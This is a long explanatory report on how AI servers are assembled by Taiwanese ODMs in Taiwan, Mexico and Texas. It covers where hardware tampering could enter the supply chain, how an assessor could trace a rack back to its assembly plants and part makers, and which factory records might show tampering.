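# Offshore Assembly of AI Servers: Who Holds Evidence of Tampering and Whether an Assessor Can Reach It

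## What an assessor is asked to find, and how an AI server is built

An AI server is a computer whose main components are accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Frontier developers, the companies with the most capable models, use thousands of these servers, but hardly any build their own. Instead they use original design manufacturers (ODMs) such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, which design and build servers that other companies sell or use under their own names. Most ODMs are Taiwanese, with plants in Taiwan, Mexico and increasingly the United States, and their parts come from many more places.

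When a developer claims that its models are safe from theft by a capable state, an outside assessor may be asked to judge the claim. Part of the job is to decide whether anyone altered the servers before they arrived. Tampering here means a deliberate, hidden change to hardware or its built-in software, made before the buyer takes delivery. It excludes accidental manufacturing faults and anything a technician does later inside the data centre.

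### What a tampered server could expose

An AI server must protect the model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training and that hold most of what it can do. A report on securing weights by the research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models long since superseded. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training. To run the model, they need only its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

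Encryption protects weights on a disk or a cable, but not inside the accelerator, which has to compute on unencrypted numbers. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first draft of a security standard for frontier developers, call the computing cores an attractive target for this reason. They add that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. Chip makers' security features may protect less than buyers expect, because commercial threat models exclude physical attack. In Nvidia's Blackwell generation, memory isolation also depends on a protected area of the server's ordinary processor, so the accelerator's security depends partly on another chip.

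The server board also has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that can control the machine remotely, even when its main processor is off. Operators use it to restart and repair machines from a distance. The BMC runs on firmware, which is software stored in a hardware component that runs before or beneath the operating system, so security tools that run in the operating system can detect little of what it does. A management network connects the BMCs, and *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists such networks among the routes an intruder could use to take model weights out of the data center.

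A compromised server may be of little use to a thief if the network effectively limits how much data can leave. Frontier weights run to terabytes, and a hidden component that can read them still has to get them out. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want the most sensitive machines on a network with no outside connection, behind hardware that caps outbound data. But that hardware also comes from a factory, so it could be tampered with too. Sabotage also needs no large outbound transfer, and the draft covers the integrity and availability of models as well as their secrecy, whereas RAND's report dealt only with theft.

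### How capable an attacker

"Safe from a capable state" has to be defined before anyone can assess it, and most of this field now uses RAND's definition. RAND sets five security levels according to the attacker a system should withstand. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, SL2 professional hackers making opportunistic attempts, and SL3 crime syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state agencies, the kind that the top countries can run more than 100 times a year. SL5 concerns the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. RAND says that a system at each of the first four levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

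In the March 2026 draft, Thiergart and colleagues describe that last attacker as an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, who spend years on the attack, have a budget of up to $1 billion, and can use access their state has built up over decades. The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants developers to be able to reach this level of security by 2028 or 2029. In 2024, RAND wrote that reaching it was "currently not possible".

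Experts disagree about what would suffice. Some of those RAND interviewed thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. Their opinions varied far more on the feasibility of supply-chain attacks than on ordinary hacking. An assessor who signs off on "SL5" is therefore taking a side in this dispute.

A state with $1 billion to spend might not bother with factories. RAND counted 38 ways to try to steal model weights, and bribing an employee may well be cheaper than altering a circuit board. But states do plan for tampering. RAND cites press reports that US spy agencies had plans in 2011 to place millions of implants. An implant is a hidden component, or a hidden change to an existing one, that gives an attacker access or control. The figure combines physical and digital implants, without a separate count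 of the physical ones. An attacker with the time and money assumed in the threat model will have checked that the altered machine passes the factory's usual tests.

### From design file to rack

According to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*, production starts with a file describing the chip's physical layout in detail, which takes a chip designer a year or longer to produce. The file is used to make photomasks, which act as stencils. A fabrication plant uses them to print the circuit layer by layer onto silicon wafers, in hundreds of steps. The wafers then usually go to a different facility, where workers and machines cut them into individual chips, or dies, test the dies, seal the good ones in packages and test them again at extreme temperatures and voltages.

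AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package, so the stacks must be ready before packaging begins. A Blackwell data-centre chip combines two processor dies with eight such stacks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout chips built in America* follows a die from a plant in Arizona some 7,000 miles to Taiwan, where TSMC does all its packaging of this type, and then through system assembly before it returns to an American data centre. In the model behind Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*, fabrication happens about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packaging about eight weeks before. An assessor sees the server many months after the stage at which someone could have altered its processor.

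Nvidia, whose accelerators dominate the market, carries out little of this process itself. According to its *2026 Annual Report*, TSMC and Samsung make its wafers, SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung sell it memory, and contractors including Hon Hai (Foxconn's formal name), Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package the final products. Its suppliers buy most of the raw materials themselves, so Nvidia may know less about the lowest tiers of its supply chain than an outsider would assume.

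Meanwhile, another factory makes the bare circuit board, a laminate of insulation and copper wiring. During board assembly, which comes next, machines place the components, including the BMC, and solder them down. Some components arrive with firmware already installed, and others receive it on the assembly line or later.

From this point on, the industry identifies manufacturing levels by "L" numbers. *Server Manufacturing Levels*, a glossary page from the Taiwanese server maker GIGABYTE, explains the four that matter most.

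| Level | What leaves the stage | What the maker typically checks |
|---|---|---|
| L6 | A "barebones" machine: main board, chassis, power supply and cooling, often without processors or memory | Depends on the supplier and the order |
| L10 | A complete server | Whether it boots, finds all its components, reports the right firmware versions and survives stress tests |
| L11 | A rack of servers with switches, power, cabling and often liquid cooling | Heat, power, coolant flow and leaks |
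| L12 | Several racks working as one cluster | Traffic between machines, storage, long runs under load |

Lockwood's *Manufacturing level* gives the same meanings for L10, L11 and L12, but the numbers are a convention, and GIGABYTE itself warns that their scope varies between makers. Another ODM's document, Wiwynn's *Supply Chain Topology*, groups board assembly and chassis work together as "L5 / L6" and places rack testing under L11. An assessor who reads "L10 tested" on a document therefore still has to ask what that particular factory did.

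The tests in this sequence establish that a server works, so one with a well-made implant can pass them. A check of firmware versions may only read the version number that the firmware itself reports. Repeated handling of the firmware also bears on tampering. According to GIGABYTE, staff may configure it at L10, align it across a rack at L11 and deploy it consistently across a cluster at L12. Different companies can run these stages at different sites, so more than one company may have loaded firmware onto the same server.

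A server has usually been shipped several times before its final delivery to the buyer. Wiwynn, for example, makes boards and chassis in Asia and sends them by air or sea to regional hubs, which add the key components, test whole racks and send them on to the data centre.

### Whose server it is

Besides ODMs there are original equipment manufacturers (OEMs), such as Dell and HPE. According to Goldberg in *Bending metal*, OEMs own the brand and the customer relationship, while ODMs handle sourcing and physical production. Goldberg calls the boundary fuzzy, with plenty of overlap in design and integration.

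This affects how far a factory is from the buyer in the supply chain, which the trade measures in tiers. Tier one sells to the buyer, tier two sells to tier one, and so on. An ODM is tier one to a cloud company that orders from it directly, but tier two to a customer who buys the same machine under an OEM's brand. A developer that rents computing from a cloud company may not be a buyer of the hardware. Nvidia says its Vera Rubin racks involve hundreds of partners and more than 350 factories in 30 countries, most of them presumably far below tier one.

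An assessor may learn less than before about who built a server from the ODM's name on the rack. In November 2025, TrendForce (2025) relayed an analyst's suggestion that Nvidia would begin supplying partners with finished L10 compute trays, starting with Vera Rubin, leaving the big ODMs little design or integration work. Tom's Hardware's *JP Morgan says Nvidia is gearing up to sell entire AI servers* described this as a step up from the previous generation, when Nvidia supplied boards at about L7 or L8. The reports were unofficial, and Wistron said it was still handling the work. Under either arrangement, an assessor must find out who built the tray as well as who built the rack.

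### Four places where tampering can enter

Someone with access to the design files for a chip or board can change them before production, so every unit carries the change. A supplier, or someone with access to its stock, can pass off an altered part as genuine. During assembly or firmware loading, an insider or intruder can alter particular units or whole batches. Someone can also intercept the goods between the factory and the buyer, alter them and send them on, which is known as interdiction.

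The differences matter because each kind of tampering leaves its evidence, if any, with different people. Interdiction can happen after the factory has closed its files, so even perfect factory records cannot rule it out. Comparing one unit with another, the most natural test, won't reveal a corrupted design file, because both units are wrong in the same way. MITRE ATT&CK's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2020), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack methods, covers any change to hardware or firmware before the final customer receives the product. It recommends physically inspecting the hardware and comparing the software that runs at start-up with a known good version. This advice is sound, but an assessor may not have a known good version to compare against.

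There are few public cases of tampering. The most famous is Bloomberg's 2018 report of spy chips on Supermicro server boards, which Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied and nobody has publicly substantiated. IAPS nonetheless counts tampering before installation among the neglected techniques that states could use. It considers parts from China especially risky but does not assume that parts from elsewhere are safe. Its concern also covers cables, cooling and power equipment, which few people would think to inspect.

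### Who does the assessing, and what they can ask for

A testing firm examines machines under a contract, which typically provides some sample units, documentation and permission to take things apart. The firm cannot demand a unit that the developer prefers to keep in service. RAND's benchmarks for outside testing become more demanding at higher security levels. SL2 calls for external reviews, SL3 for an elite outside team with access to design and code, and SL4 for testers with experience of intelligence agencies. These benchmarks are recommendations to developers and give the tester no rights.

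An audit firm mostly examines records and questions the people who keep them. It can ask the developer's management for documents, interviews and signed statements, and its main leverage is that it can refuse to give a clean opinion. A non-profit evaluator such as METR usually has less leverage. It works by invitation, often on the model rather than the hardware it runs on, and can apply pressure mainly by publishing what it found and what the developer withheld.

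A government evaluation institute normally has little power to compel cooperation. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute have worked largely through voluntary agreements with developers. Under a US framework that the Federation of American Scientists describes, the government asks participating developers for access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before the first release to trusted partners. Access to a model is of little help in judging the board it runs on. Customs services, courts and intelligence agencies have compulsory powers, but an evaluation institute cannot simply use those powers itself.

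None of these assessors can normally demand anything from an ODM, let alone from its suppliers. They have to go through the developer, whose purchase contract may include an audit right, which lets a customer or someone the customer names inspect a supplier's site or records. If the developer rents its servers, the cloud company holds that contract, so the assessor has to persuade the cloud company as well as the developer.

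## Tracing a rack back to its assembly plants and part makers

An assessor can learn a fair amount about a rack's origin by asking only the developer. Labels on the rack and its trays usually give a model number, a serial number and, on most goods imported into the United States, a country of origin. Many parts also carry their own marks. A bare circuit board normally has its maker's logo and a file number from the safety-testing company UL, which anyone can look up in UL's public directory. Memory modules and optical transceivers (plugs that convert electrical signals into light and back) each contain a chip that stores a maker's code, a part number and a date.

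These marks are only leads, because counterfeiters copy labels and an attacker who can rewrite a part's firmware can probably rewrite its stored serial number too. Still, an assessor with a camera and one opened tray should be able to compile a list of company names in a day, including some that the developer's purchasing staff have never heard of. For each name, the assessor then has to find the site's address, the legal entity that runs it, and what that entity did to the machine.

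### Who assembles AI servers, and where

Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron build most of the world's AI servers, according to Tom's Hardware. Wiwynn, a Wistron affiliate, builds mainly for large cloud companies. Inventec and Pegatron, also Taiwanese, rank behind them. Taiwan is still the centre of the business. Nvidia counts 25 factory sites there that contribute components to its Vera Rubin racks.

Foxconn makes almost everything from boards to finished racks. Nvidia's *Foxconn Expands Blackwell Testing and Production With New Factories* described plants for the Blackwell generation in the United States, Mexico and Taiwan, and a plan to copy the same production lines around the world. Identical lines would help an assessor because the plants would probably keep the same kinds of records, but any corrupted process would also be copied to every plant. *Foxconn scales AI server production in US and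 Mexico* (Tu, 2026) reported that Foxconn is now scaling up in those two countries while keeping its Asian expansion diversified. Much of its cloud-server business belongs to Foxconn Industrial Internet, a subsidiary listed in Shanghai, so the name "Foxconn" on a purchase order doesn't establish which company holds the records or which country's law applies to it.

Quanta builds servers and racks, largely for American cloud companies. Its main plants are in Taoyuan, in northern Taiwan, and it has others in California, Tennessee and Thailand. Wistron is strongest in the boards that carry Nvidia's chips. It makes these boards in Taiwan and now in Texas, and it also has a plant in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, across the border from El Paso. Wiwynn operates in Taiwan, Malaysia, Juárez and, since 2026, Texas.

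According to Quintana's *Dónde ‘se fabrica’ la inteligencia artificial* (2026), Mexico's server boom began in Juárez and Guadalajara. Juárez already had Taiwanese factories making simpler electronics. IELP Blog's *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers*, drawing on the Financial Times, describes new lines there that assemble servers from parts shipped from Asia and stack them in racks that can weigh more than two tonnes. Trucks then carry the racks over the border. A container unloaded at Los Angeles reaches Mexico in under two days. Pegatron reportedly has five assembly plants in Juárez.

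Manufacturers are still expanding in Mexico. In August 2026 Inventec announced a $450 million investment in Juárez, and in April Foxconn said it was building one of the world's largest AI server factories near Guadalajara, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*. The article counts Flex among the Taiwanese manufacturers in Mexico, but Flex is registered in Singapore and run from Texas. An assessor who copied this small error would list a Flex factory under the wrong jurisdiction.

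Southeast Asia is a smaller but not negligible source of finished servers. IELP Blog ranks Vietnam third among suppliers of servers to the United States, behind Taiwan and Mexico. The region is more important as a source of parts.

### What the trade figures count

Taiwan and Mexico together supply about 70% of the servers that the United States imports. In the first half of 2026, Taiwan supplied about 36% and Mexico 34.5%, according to figures from the Mexican bank Banamex reported by Mexico News Daily. Mexico overtook Taiwan in May and supplied nearly 40% over the second quarter. China's share had fallen to 2%, from 60.4% of US purchases of computer equipment in 2017. "Computer equipment" may be a broader category than servers, so the two Chinese figures may not be directly comparable.

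The dollar totals are harder to use, because each source counts different goods over a different period. The table gives Mexico's exports in 2026.

| Source | Goods counted | Destination | Months | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quintana | Tariff heading 8471: all data-processing machines | World | January–April | $53.2 billion |
| Channel Insider | "Enterprise servers" | United States | January–May | $46.9 billion |
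| Mexico News Daily, from Banamex | Servers for AI data centres | United States | January–June | $60.4 billion |
| S&P Global | Computer servers | World | January–June | $82.9 billion |
| El Economista | Computer equipment, including storage and peripherals | United States | January–July | $90.8 billion |

Heading 8471, which Quintana uses, also covers laptops and disk drives. Banamex's figures, as reported, have no tariff code, and neither do those in S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Mexico’s Server Boom Reshapes AI Data Center Supply Chains* (2026) and El Economista's *México, primer exportador de equipo de cómputo a Estados Unidos* (2026). Channel Insider's *Taiwanese Server Makers Turn Mexico Into a Major US AI Hub* (2026) gives the $46.9 billion as a five-month total. IELP Blog gives the same number for seven months, which can't be right if Mexico had already sold $60.4 billion in six.

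Banamex's figures are also slightly inconsistent. It puts Taiwan's sales at $72.2 billion. If that is 36% of the market, Mexico's 34.5% should be about $69 billion, well above the $60.4 billion reported. The shares and the dollar totals may come from different datasets, or somebody may have copied a figure wrongly (60.4 is also China's percentage for 2017). The shares are good enough to show where final assembly happens, but none of these totals can support a claim about a particular shipment.

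Tariff codes can mislead an assessor even when a source gives them. De Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, use three codes to follow AI hardware: 8471.50 for complete servers such as Nvidia's DGX, 8471.80 for boards that hold several accelerators, and 8473.30 for parts such as graphics cards. In July 2025 the United States and Taiwan each reported about $13 billion of trade with the other under the three codes combined. US customs put most of it under 8471.50, while Taiwan recorded more under the other two codes. An assessor who searches only for "servers" in one country's data could miss most of what the other country calls boards and parts. The separate code for graphics processors helps little because US imports under it are far smaller than Nvidia's output would imply. De Soyres and colleagues suggest that the chips often travel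 inside larger assemblies.

Even a correct figure gives only the last country. In the first half of 2026, Mexico imported $28.4 billion of computer servers from Taiwan, nearly twice as much as in all of 2025, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. That equals about a third of the value of the servers Mexico exported in the same months. Some of the imports may have stayed in Mexico or been exported later, but most likely a large share of "Mexican" servers already counted as servers for customs purposes when they arrived. For those servers, a Taiwanese plant built the tray, and a Mexican plant added parts, put it in a rack and tested it.

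Mexico News Daily's *Mexico in Numbers* cites an estimate from the bank UBS that imports make up more than 95% of the inputs in computers and electronics assembled in Mexico. A deputy economy minister of Chihuahua, the state that includes Juárez, thought 3–7% Mexican content per server was a realistic goal, compared with 39% for cars.

The label on a rack can omit earlier assembly sites because customs law generally assigns origin to the last place where goods underwent a substantial change. Lawyers argue about what counts as substantial. US import statistics follow origin, whereas Mexican export statistics count what leaves Mexico, so a rack that received only its final test in Juárez could be recorded as Taiwanese in the US figures and as a Mexican export in Mexico's. An assessor who sees "Assembled in Mexico" should ask for a Mexican address and, almost always, an Asian one as well.

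### How much the new American plants change

Three Texan sites account for most of the recent news about American-built AI servers, and they do quite different work.

Wistron's plant in Fort Worth opened on July 21, 2026. *Wistron opens first US mass-production plant* (Lee, 2026) describes it as the first such plant in the United States among Nvidia's ODM partners. According to Nvidia's *Built in Fort Worth*, the plant makes boards. One production cell makes the GB300 superchip, a board with one Grace processor and two Blackwell Ultra accelerators, and another will make the Vera Rubin equivalent. The plant is scaling up to tens of thousands of boards a month. A full rack takes 36 boards, so every 10,000 would fill about 280 racks. Another factory has to build those racks, and Nvidia's announcement does not name it.

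Wiwynn's plant in Socorro, just outside El Paso, works nearer the end of the assembly chain. Amazon says Wiwynn manufactures and integrates server systems and racks for its data centres, and *Wiwynn expands US, Mexico plants, aiming to double capacity by 2027* (Lee, 2026) reported in September that mass production had begun. According to *Amazon and Wiwynn say their expansion into Socorro will open around 1,000* (Tricarico, 2026), Wiwynn has put $1.6 billion into the site and expects to employ 4,000 people there at full capacity. *Why Wiwynn chose El Paso for its first US plant* (Lee, 2026) explains that Wiwynn chose the location because its Juárez plant is less than an hour away and supports it. *Wiwynn brings cobots to L10 server assembly* (Lee, 2026) describes new assembly robots and a central cooling system for testing liquid-cooled racks at both El Paso and Wiwynn's third Mexican plant.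 A machine whose paperwork lists a Texas address may well have passed through a Mexican plant, so an assessor should ask about the two together.

Reuters' *Foxconn to deploy humanoid robots at Houston AI server plant* (2025) reported that Foxconn's Houston operation builds whole AI servers for Nvidia. Yicai's *英伟达携手富士康在休斯敦生产模块化AI计算单元* (2026) reports that Foxconn will also build larger modular units there, due in early 2027, containing Vera Rubin computing equipment that is already integrated and tested. A customer with a prepared site could have one working within 14 days of delivery. This speeds up deployment but gives an assessor fewer chances to look inside than the old process, in which trays and racks arrived separately over weeks.

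Houston also shows why an assessor needs legal names. TrendForce's *Foxconn Leased Texas Plants to Expand AI Server Capacity* (2025) identifies the subsidiary Foxconn Assembly LLC as the tenant of two plants there. According to The Real Deal's *Foxconn to pour $72M into Apple AI server manufacturing facility in Houston* (2026), another Foxconn affiliate bought buildings on Fairbanks North Houston Road and leased them to Q-Edge, a Foxconn subsidiary that makes servers for Apple. A request for production logs addressed to "Foxconn Houston" could therefore reach the wrong company. Sources also differ on where plants are. Nvidia's partner page puts the Wistron plant in Dallas, while its announcement puts it in Fort Worth, and many articles place the Socorro plant in El Paso.

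Company disclosures are an easy way to identify assembly plants, because they usually give the entity, the floor area and the price. *Taiwan tech firms' Texas factory commitments total US$2.9 billion* (Wang, 2026) adds up such disclosures by eight Taiwanese manufacturers since January 2024. The disclosures cover property and investment, not production, so they help locate plants but don't show what happens inside them.

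Much of what goes into these plants still comes from Asia. TSMC's factory in Phoenix makes Blackwell wafers in volume, according to Nvidia, but the chips have then gone to Taiwan for packaging. Amkor, a packaging firm, is building a plant in Arizona that could eventually do this work in the United States. Nvidia's *Building in America, for America* also lists optical suppliers: Coherent is expanding in Texas, Corning is expanding in Texas and North Carolina, and Lumentum is setting up a new factory in North Carolina. The page's list of partners also includes Caterpillar, which supplies generators, and Bechtel, which does construction work. Its map counts sites that were operating, under construction or only announced on July 1, 2026, so a site's presence on the map is not evidence that a part in a delivered rack came from there.

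The American plants therefore move the last steps of assembly without removing many names from the list. The move helps somewhat, because a finished rack that travels a few hundred miles by road spends less time being handled by third parties than one that crosses the Pacific, and an American factory is easier to visit or sue. But an implant in a part from Asia would pass through a plant in Texas just as it would through one in Juárez.

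### Below the assembler

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said at the Fort Worth opening that the system built around the GB300 superchip has one and a half million parts. Nobody will trace them all, so it is sensible to start with the parts that both run code and carry data. Parts that do neither, such as steel rails, can be traced later.

The BMC needs attention early because of its control over the machine. Aspeed, a Taiwanese company, designs most of the world's BMC chips and pays contract chip plants to make them. Nuvoton, also Taiwanese, is a smaller rival. The firmware often starts as OpenBMC, a shared open-source project, or as a product of the American firm AMI, and then the chip company, the ODM or the cloud company changes it. The site list therefore needs a line for the people who built and signed the BMC's firmware, since they may work in a different country from the people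 who made the chip. The same applies to network cards and solid-state drives, which also contain processors with their own firmware.

High-bandwidth memory comes mostly from plants in South Korea, though Micron also makes it in Taiwan and Japan. This memory holds the model's weights while the accelerator runs, but once sealed in the accelerator's package, it is among the hardest parts for an outsider to swap. Ordinary memory and storage are more exposed to tampering and come from more places. In China, SK Hynix makes standard memory chips in Wuxi, and Samsung makes flash memory for drives in Xi'an.

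Optical transceivers probably deserve more suspicion than any other part that still has strong ties to China. Two Chinese companies, Innolight and Eoptolink, are among the largest makers, alongside Coherent of the United States and Fabrinet, which assembles optical parts for other companies in Thailand. A modern transceiver has a controller with its own firmware, and traffic leaving the rack passes through the transceiver. Encryption would protect the contents of that traffic, but a tampered transceiver could still disrupt it. Innolight and Eoptolink have both opened plants in Thailand, so an assessor can't determine who controls the factory from a "Made in Thailand" label, only where the unit was finished.

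Nearly every signal in the machine crosses a circuit board, though bare boards run no code. Important makers include Taiwan's Unimicron and Gold Circuit, as well as Victory Giant in Huizhou, southern China. Analysts have identified Victory Giant as a major supplier of boards for Nvidia's AI systems. Several Taiwanese and American board makers also run factories in mainland China. An added component or an altered copper layer could be hard to see on a board with 20 or more layers. The buyer normally has no dealings with the company that made the board.

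Power and cooling equipment is mostly simple hardware, but some of it runs code. Delta and Lite-On of Taiwan lead in server power supplies, with factories in countries including Thailand, Vietnam and mainland China. A rack's power shelf contains controllers that usually report to the same management network as the BMCs. Taiwanese firms such as Asia Vital Components and Auras make many of the metal plates that carry coolant over the chips, in factories in China and Vietnam. These plates contain no electronics, but the pumps and leak detectors attached to the cooling system run code, and an attacker who controlled them could shut a rack down without reaching the weights.

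Cables range from plain copper, which carries data but runs no code, to active cables with signal-processing chips in the plugs. Two large suppliers, the American company Amphenol and the Chinese company Luxshare, both manufacture in China.

China's 2% share of US computer-equipment purchases is thus little evidence of where the parts inside the machines were made. By a much broader measure of AI goods, Taiwan, China and Hong Kong together accounted for 42.5% of world exports in the first half of 2026, and Mexico for only 4.8% (Tapia 2026, *México casi duplica su peso exportador en bienes para la IA*). An assessor cannot use trade statistics to trace a Chinese circuit board that is built into a tray in Taiwan and then into a rack in Mexico.

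### A worked example: the GB300 NVL72

Suppose a developer in Texas receives a GB300 NVL72 rack, and the purchase order names Foxconn. The rack has 18 compute trays, which hold a total of 72 accelerators and 36 Grace processors. It also has nine trays of switches that connect the accelerators, a spine of copper cables, power shelves and liquid cooling. Which assembly plants and part makers could an assessor identify from published information?

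In this table, "public" means a company or news report has stated the link for this kind of machine. "Inferred" means evidence about a related product or the market in general suggests the link. "Unknown" means only private records could establish the link.

| Stage or part | Likely firms | Likely places | Firm | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia | United States, with teams elsewhere | Public | Inferred |
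| Accelerator wafers | TSMC | Taiwan or Arizona | Public | Unknown |
| Accelerator packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Public | Public |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Micron or Samsung | Mostly South Korea | Inferred | Inferred |
| Package substrate (the small board under the chip) | Unimicron, Kinsus or Ibiden | Taiwan or Japan | Inferred | Unknown |
| Superchip board, assembly | Wistron, perhaps others | Texas or Taiwan | Inferred | Unknown |
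| Superchip board, bare | Victory Giant, Unimicron or others | China or Taiwan | Inferred | Unknown |
| BMC chip | Aspeed | Taiwan | Inferred | Inferred |
| BMC firmware | Nvidia, perhaps changed by Foxconn | Several possible | Inferred | Unknown |
| Copper cable spine | Amphenol, perhaps others | Several possible | Inferred | Unknown |
| Power shelves | Delta, Lite-On or others | Thailand, China or elsewhere | Unknown | Unknown |
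| Cold plates and leak sensors | Several Taiwanese and American firms | China, Vietnam or Taiwan | Unknown | Unknown |
| Optical transceivers | Fabrinet, Innolight or others | Thailand or China | Inferred | Unknown |
| Final assembly and rack test | Foxconn | Texas, Mexico or Taiwan | Public | Unknown |

Packaging is the only row where published information identifies both the firm and the country. Several of the inferences are also weaker than they look. Nvidia names Unimicron (under its initials, UMTC) and Kinsus as partners for Vera Rubin, the generation after this one, along with the packaging firm SPIL and the testing firm KYEC. Nvidia probably used many of the same companies for the GB300, since qualifying a new supplier takes time, but the list is not proof that it did.

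In the board assembly row, a single private record can shorten the list. Wistron made these boards in Taiwan before the Fort Worth plant opened and may still do so, so public records can't settle whether the boards in a rack built after July 2026 came from Taiwan or the United States. Wistron can presumably match a board's serial number to a plant in seconds, and Foxconn can presumably look up where a rack was tested just as quickly. For these rows, the assessor only needs someone at each company who is willing to run the search.

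For the lower rows, even Foxconn may not know which factory pressed a given bare board if it bought the assembled board from Wistron, or which plant made the controller inside a power shelf. The ODM can pass the question down the supply chain, but each supplier has its own reasons for not answering.

### Racks for Google's and Amazon's chips

Frontier developers also use accelerators that cloud companies design for themselves. Google's TPUs run its own Gemini models and some of Anthropic's work, and Amazon has said that Anthropic uses its Trainium chips, as the Taipei Times (2025) reported. TSMC makes both families of chip, so the chipmaking end of the trace looks much like Nvidia's, but the assemblers are harder to identify.

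For Trainium, the public evidence points to Wiwynn but doesn't confirm it. Amazon's announcement about Socorro doesn't mention the chip, but it quotes a vice-president of Annapurna Labs, the Amazon unit that designs Trainium, who is "proud to deliver cutting-edge chips" as part of the investment. DIGITIMES's *AWS Trainium 3 ramp set to boost Taiwan suppliers* reports that Taiwanese companies supply assembly, cooling and slide rails for the servers. An assessor could fairly write "Wiwynn, inferred" and ask Amazon to confirm it.

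Google discloses little about who builds its TPU racks. Industry analysts usually name Celestica, a Canadian manufacturer with large plants in Thailand, and some of the Taiwanese ODMs. Google links its TPU racks into larger clusters with optical connections, so transceivers and optical switches matter more than they do for a single NVL72, where copper carries the traffic between accelerators.

The bigger difference is who can answer questions. Google and Amazon each design the chip, choose the assembler and usually run the data centre, so one company should hold most of the upper part of the trace. A developer that rents the machines may hold none of it. There are exceptions. Broadcom, which helps Google design TPUs, said in late 2025 that Anthropic had ordered complete racks from it. That makes Broadcom Anthropic's tier-one supplier and puts the factory that built the racks at least one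 tier further away.

### What to request first

The most useful document is usually the buyer's own asset register, with the model and serial number of every rack and tray, matched to purchase orders. Without it, the assessor cannot tell whether later answers concern the machines on the floor or some other batch. For rented hardware, the assessor must ask the cloud company for this record, and cannot begin the trace if the company refuses.

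Once the assessor has the serial numbers, they should ask the tier-one supplier for a build history by site. For each range of serial numbers, the history should state which legal entity did the board assembly, the server assembly and the rack test, and at which address. This is better than asking for a list of factories because the supplier has to consult its traceability records, the factory logs that link a serial number to the parts, machines and tests behind it. The request is also short enough that a cooperative supplier might answer within a week.

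The assessor next needs the bill of materials, which lists every part in the design, and the approved vendor list, which names the makers approved to supply each part. Large manufacturers try to approve more than one maker per part, so a bill of materials may give a single part number for a transceiver that any of three companies could have supplied. Only the factory's log will show which company's transceiver went into a particular machine. For parts that run code, the assessor should also ask who built the firmware, who signed it and where it was loaded.

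An assessor can check the supplier's account against customs papers. A US import entry includes a code derived from the manufacturer's name and address, and the importer should have a copy. Published customs rulings can also help, though less directly. For instance, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), issued in March, answers an importer's request for a decision on an AI server rack. An applicant for an origin ruling normally has to explain where the main parts come from and what happens to them at each stage. The ruling won't identify the assessor's own rack, but it shows how an importer described a similar one when accuracy had legal consequences.

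Many buyers first offer a tier-one supplier list, which is a poor substitute for any of these. It names companies but often omits their factories, and it may date from last year's audit. It seldom links suppliers to products, so a list that includes both Delta and Lite-On doesn't show which one made the rack's power supplies. A developer that bought through Dell can provide a complete and honest tier-one list that includes no ODM.

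Buyers who order directly from an ODM usually know its main plants and who makes the most expensive parts, because they or Nvidia chose those parts. They tend not to know who makes the tier-two parts that the ODM chose itself, such as bare boards, power controllers and ordinary cables. Few can name even one tier-three supplier, such as the company that sells laminate to the board maker or microcontrollers to the power-supply maker. An assessor who needs to trace parts that far has to rely on each supplier to question the next, and Chinese law may restrict what a supplier in China can tell a foreigner who is mapping its supply chain.

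## Factory records that could show tampering

Once an assessor knows which plants built a server, the next step is to find out what records those plants keep. Plants record a lot, mainly to work out why some boards fail. Workers and machines scan a board's serial number at each station, and the factory's main production database, called a manufacturing execution system (MES), stores the results. These logs weren't designed to detect tampering, but someone who alters a board on a modern line has to make the change consistent with a dozen of them.

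### The board line

Most small components arrive on reels that hold thousands of them. According to Ford's *IPC-1782 Standard for Traceability Supporting Counterfeit Components*, a thorough factory logs the purchase order, the maker's name and part number, the batch code, the place of manufacture and an ID for each reel on arrival. The supplier may also send a certificate of conformity, a signed promise that the parts meet the specification. Receiving staff usually compare the certificate with the label and don't open the parts.

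A placement machine then picks components off the reels and sets them on a bare board, which already has its own ID. The machine's log can include which reel was feeding it, each reel change, failed pick-ups and every stoppage. The machine also counts the parts it uses, so the factory can compare that total with the number the boards required. The two never match exactly, because the machines often drop tiny parts.

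After an oven has melted the solder, the board goes through automated optical inspection, in which cameras photograph it and software looks for missing, crooked or wrong parts. X-ray machines examine the joints hidden under larger chips. These images are probably the most useful evidence of tampering that the line produces, but they are also among the first data a factory deletes, because they take up far more space than pass/fail results. Some plants save only the images of failures.

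An in-circuit tester presses probes against the board and measures its electrical behaviour at many points. Factories can save every measurement or only the pass or fail result. The measurements are more useful to an assessor, because an added component might shift a value slightly but leave it within limits.

At the programming station, a machine writes firmware to chips such as the BMC's memory and logs the version, the result and a checksum, a short number computed from the file. Some devices also receive a secret key and a matching certificate, either here or earlier at the chip maker. The buyer can later use these for attestation, in which a device produces a cryptographic statement of its identity and the firmware it is running. The company that signs the certificates, usually the chip maker or the brand owner, should have its own list of them, which a factory insider can't rewrite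 alone.

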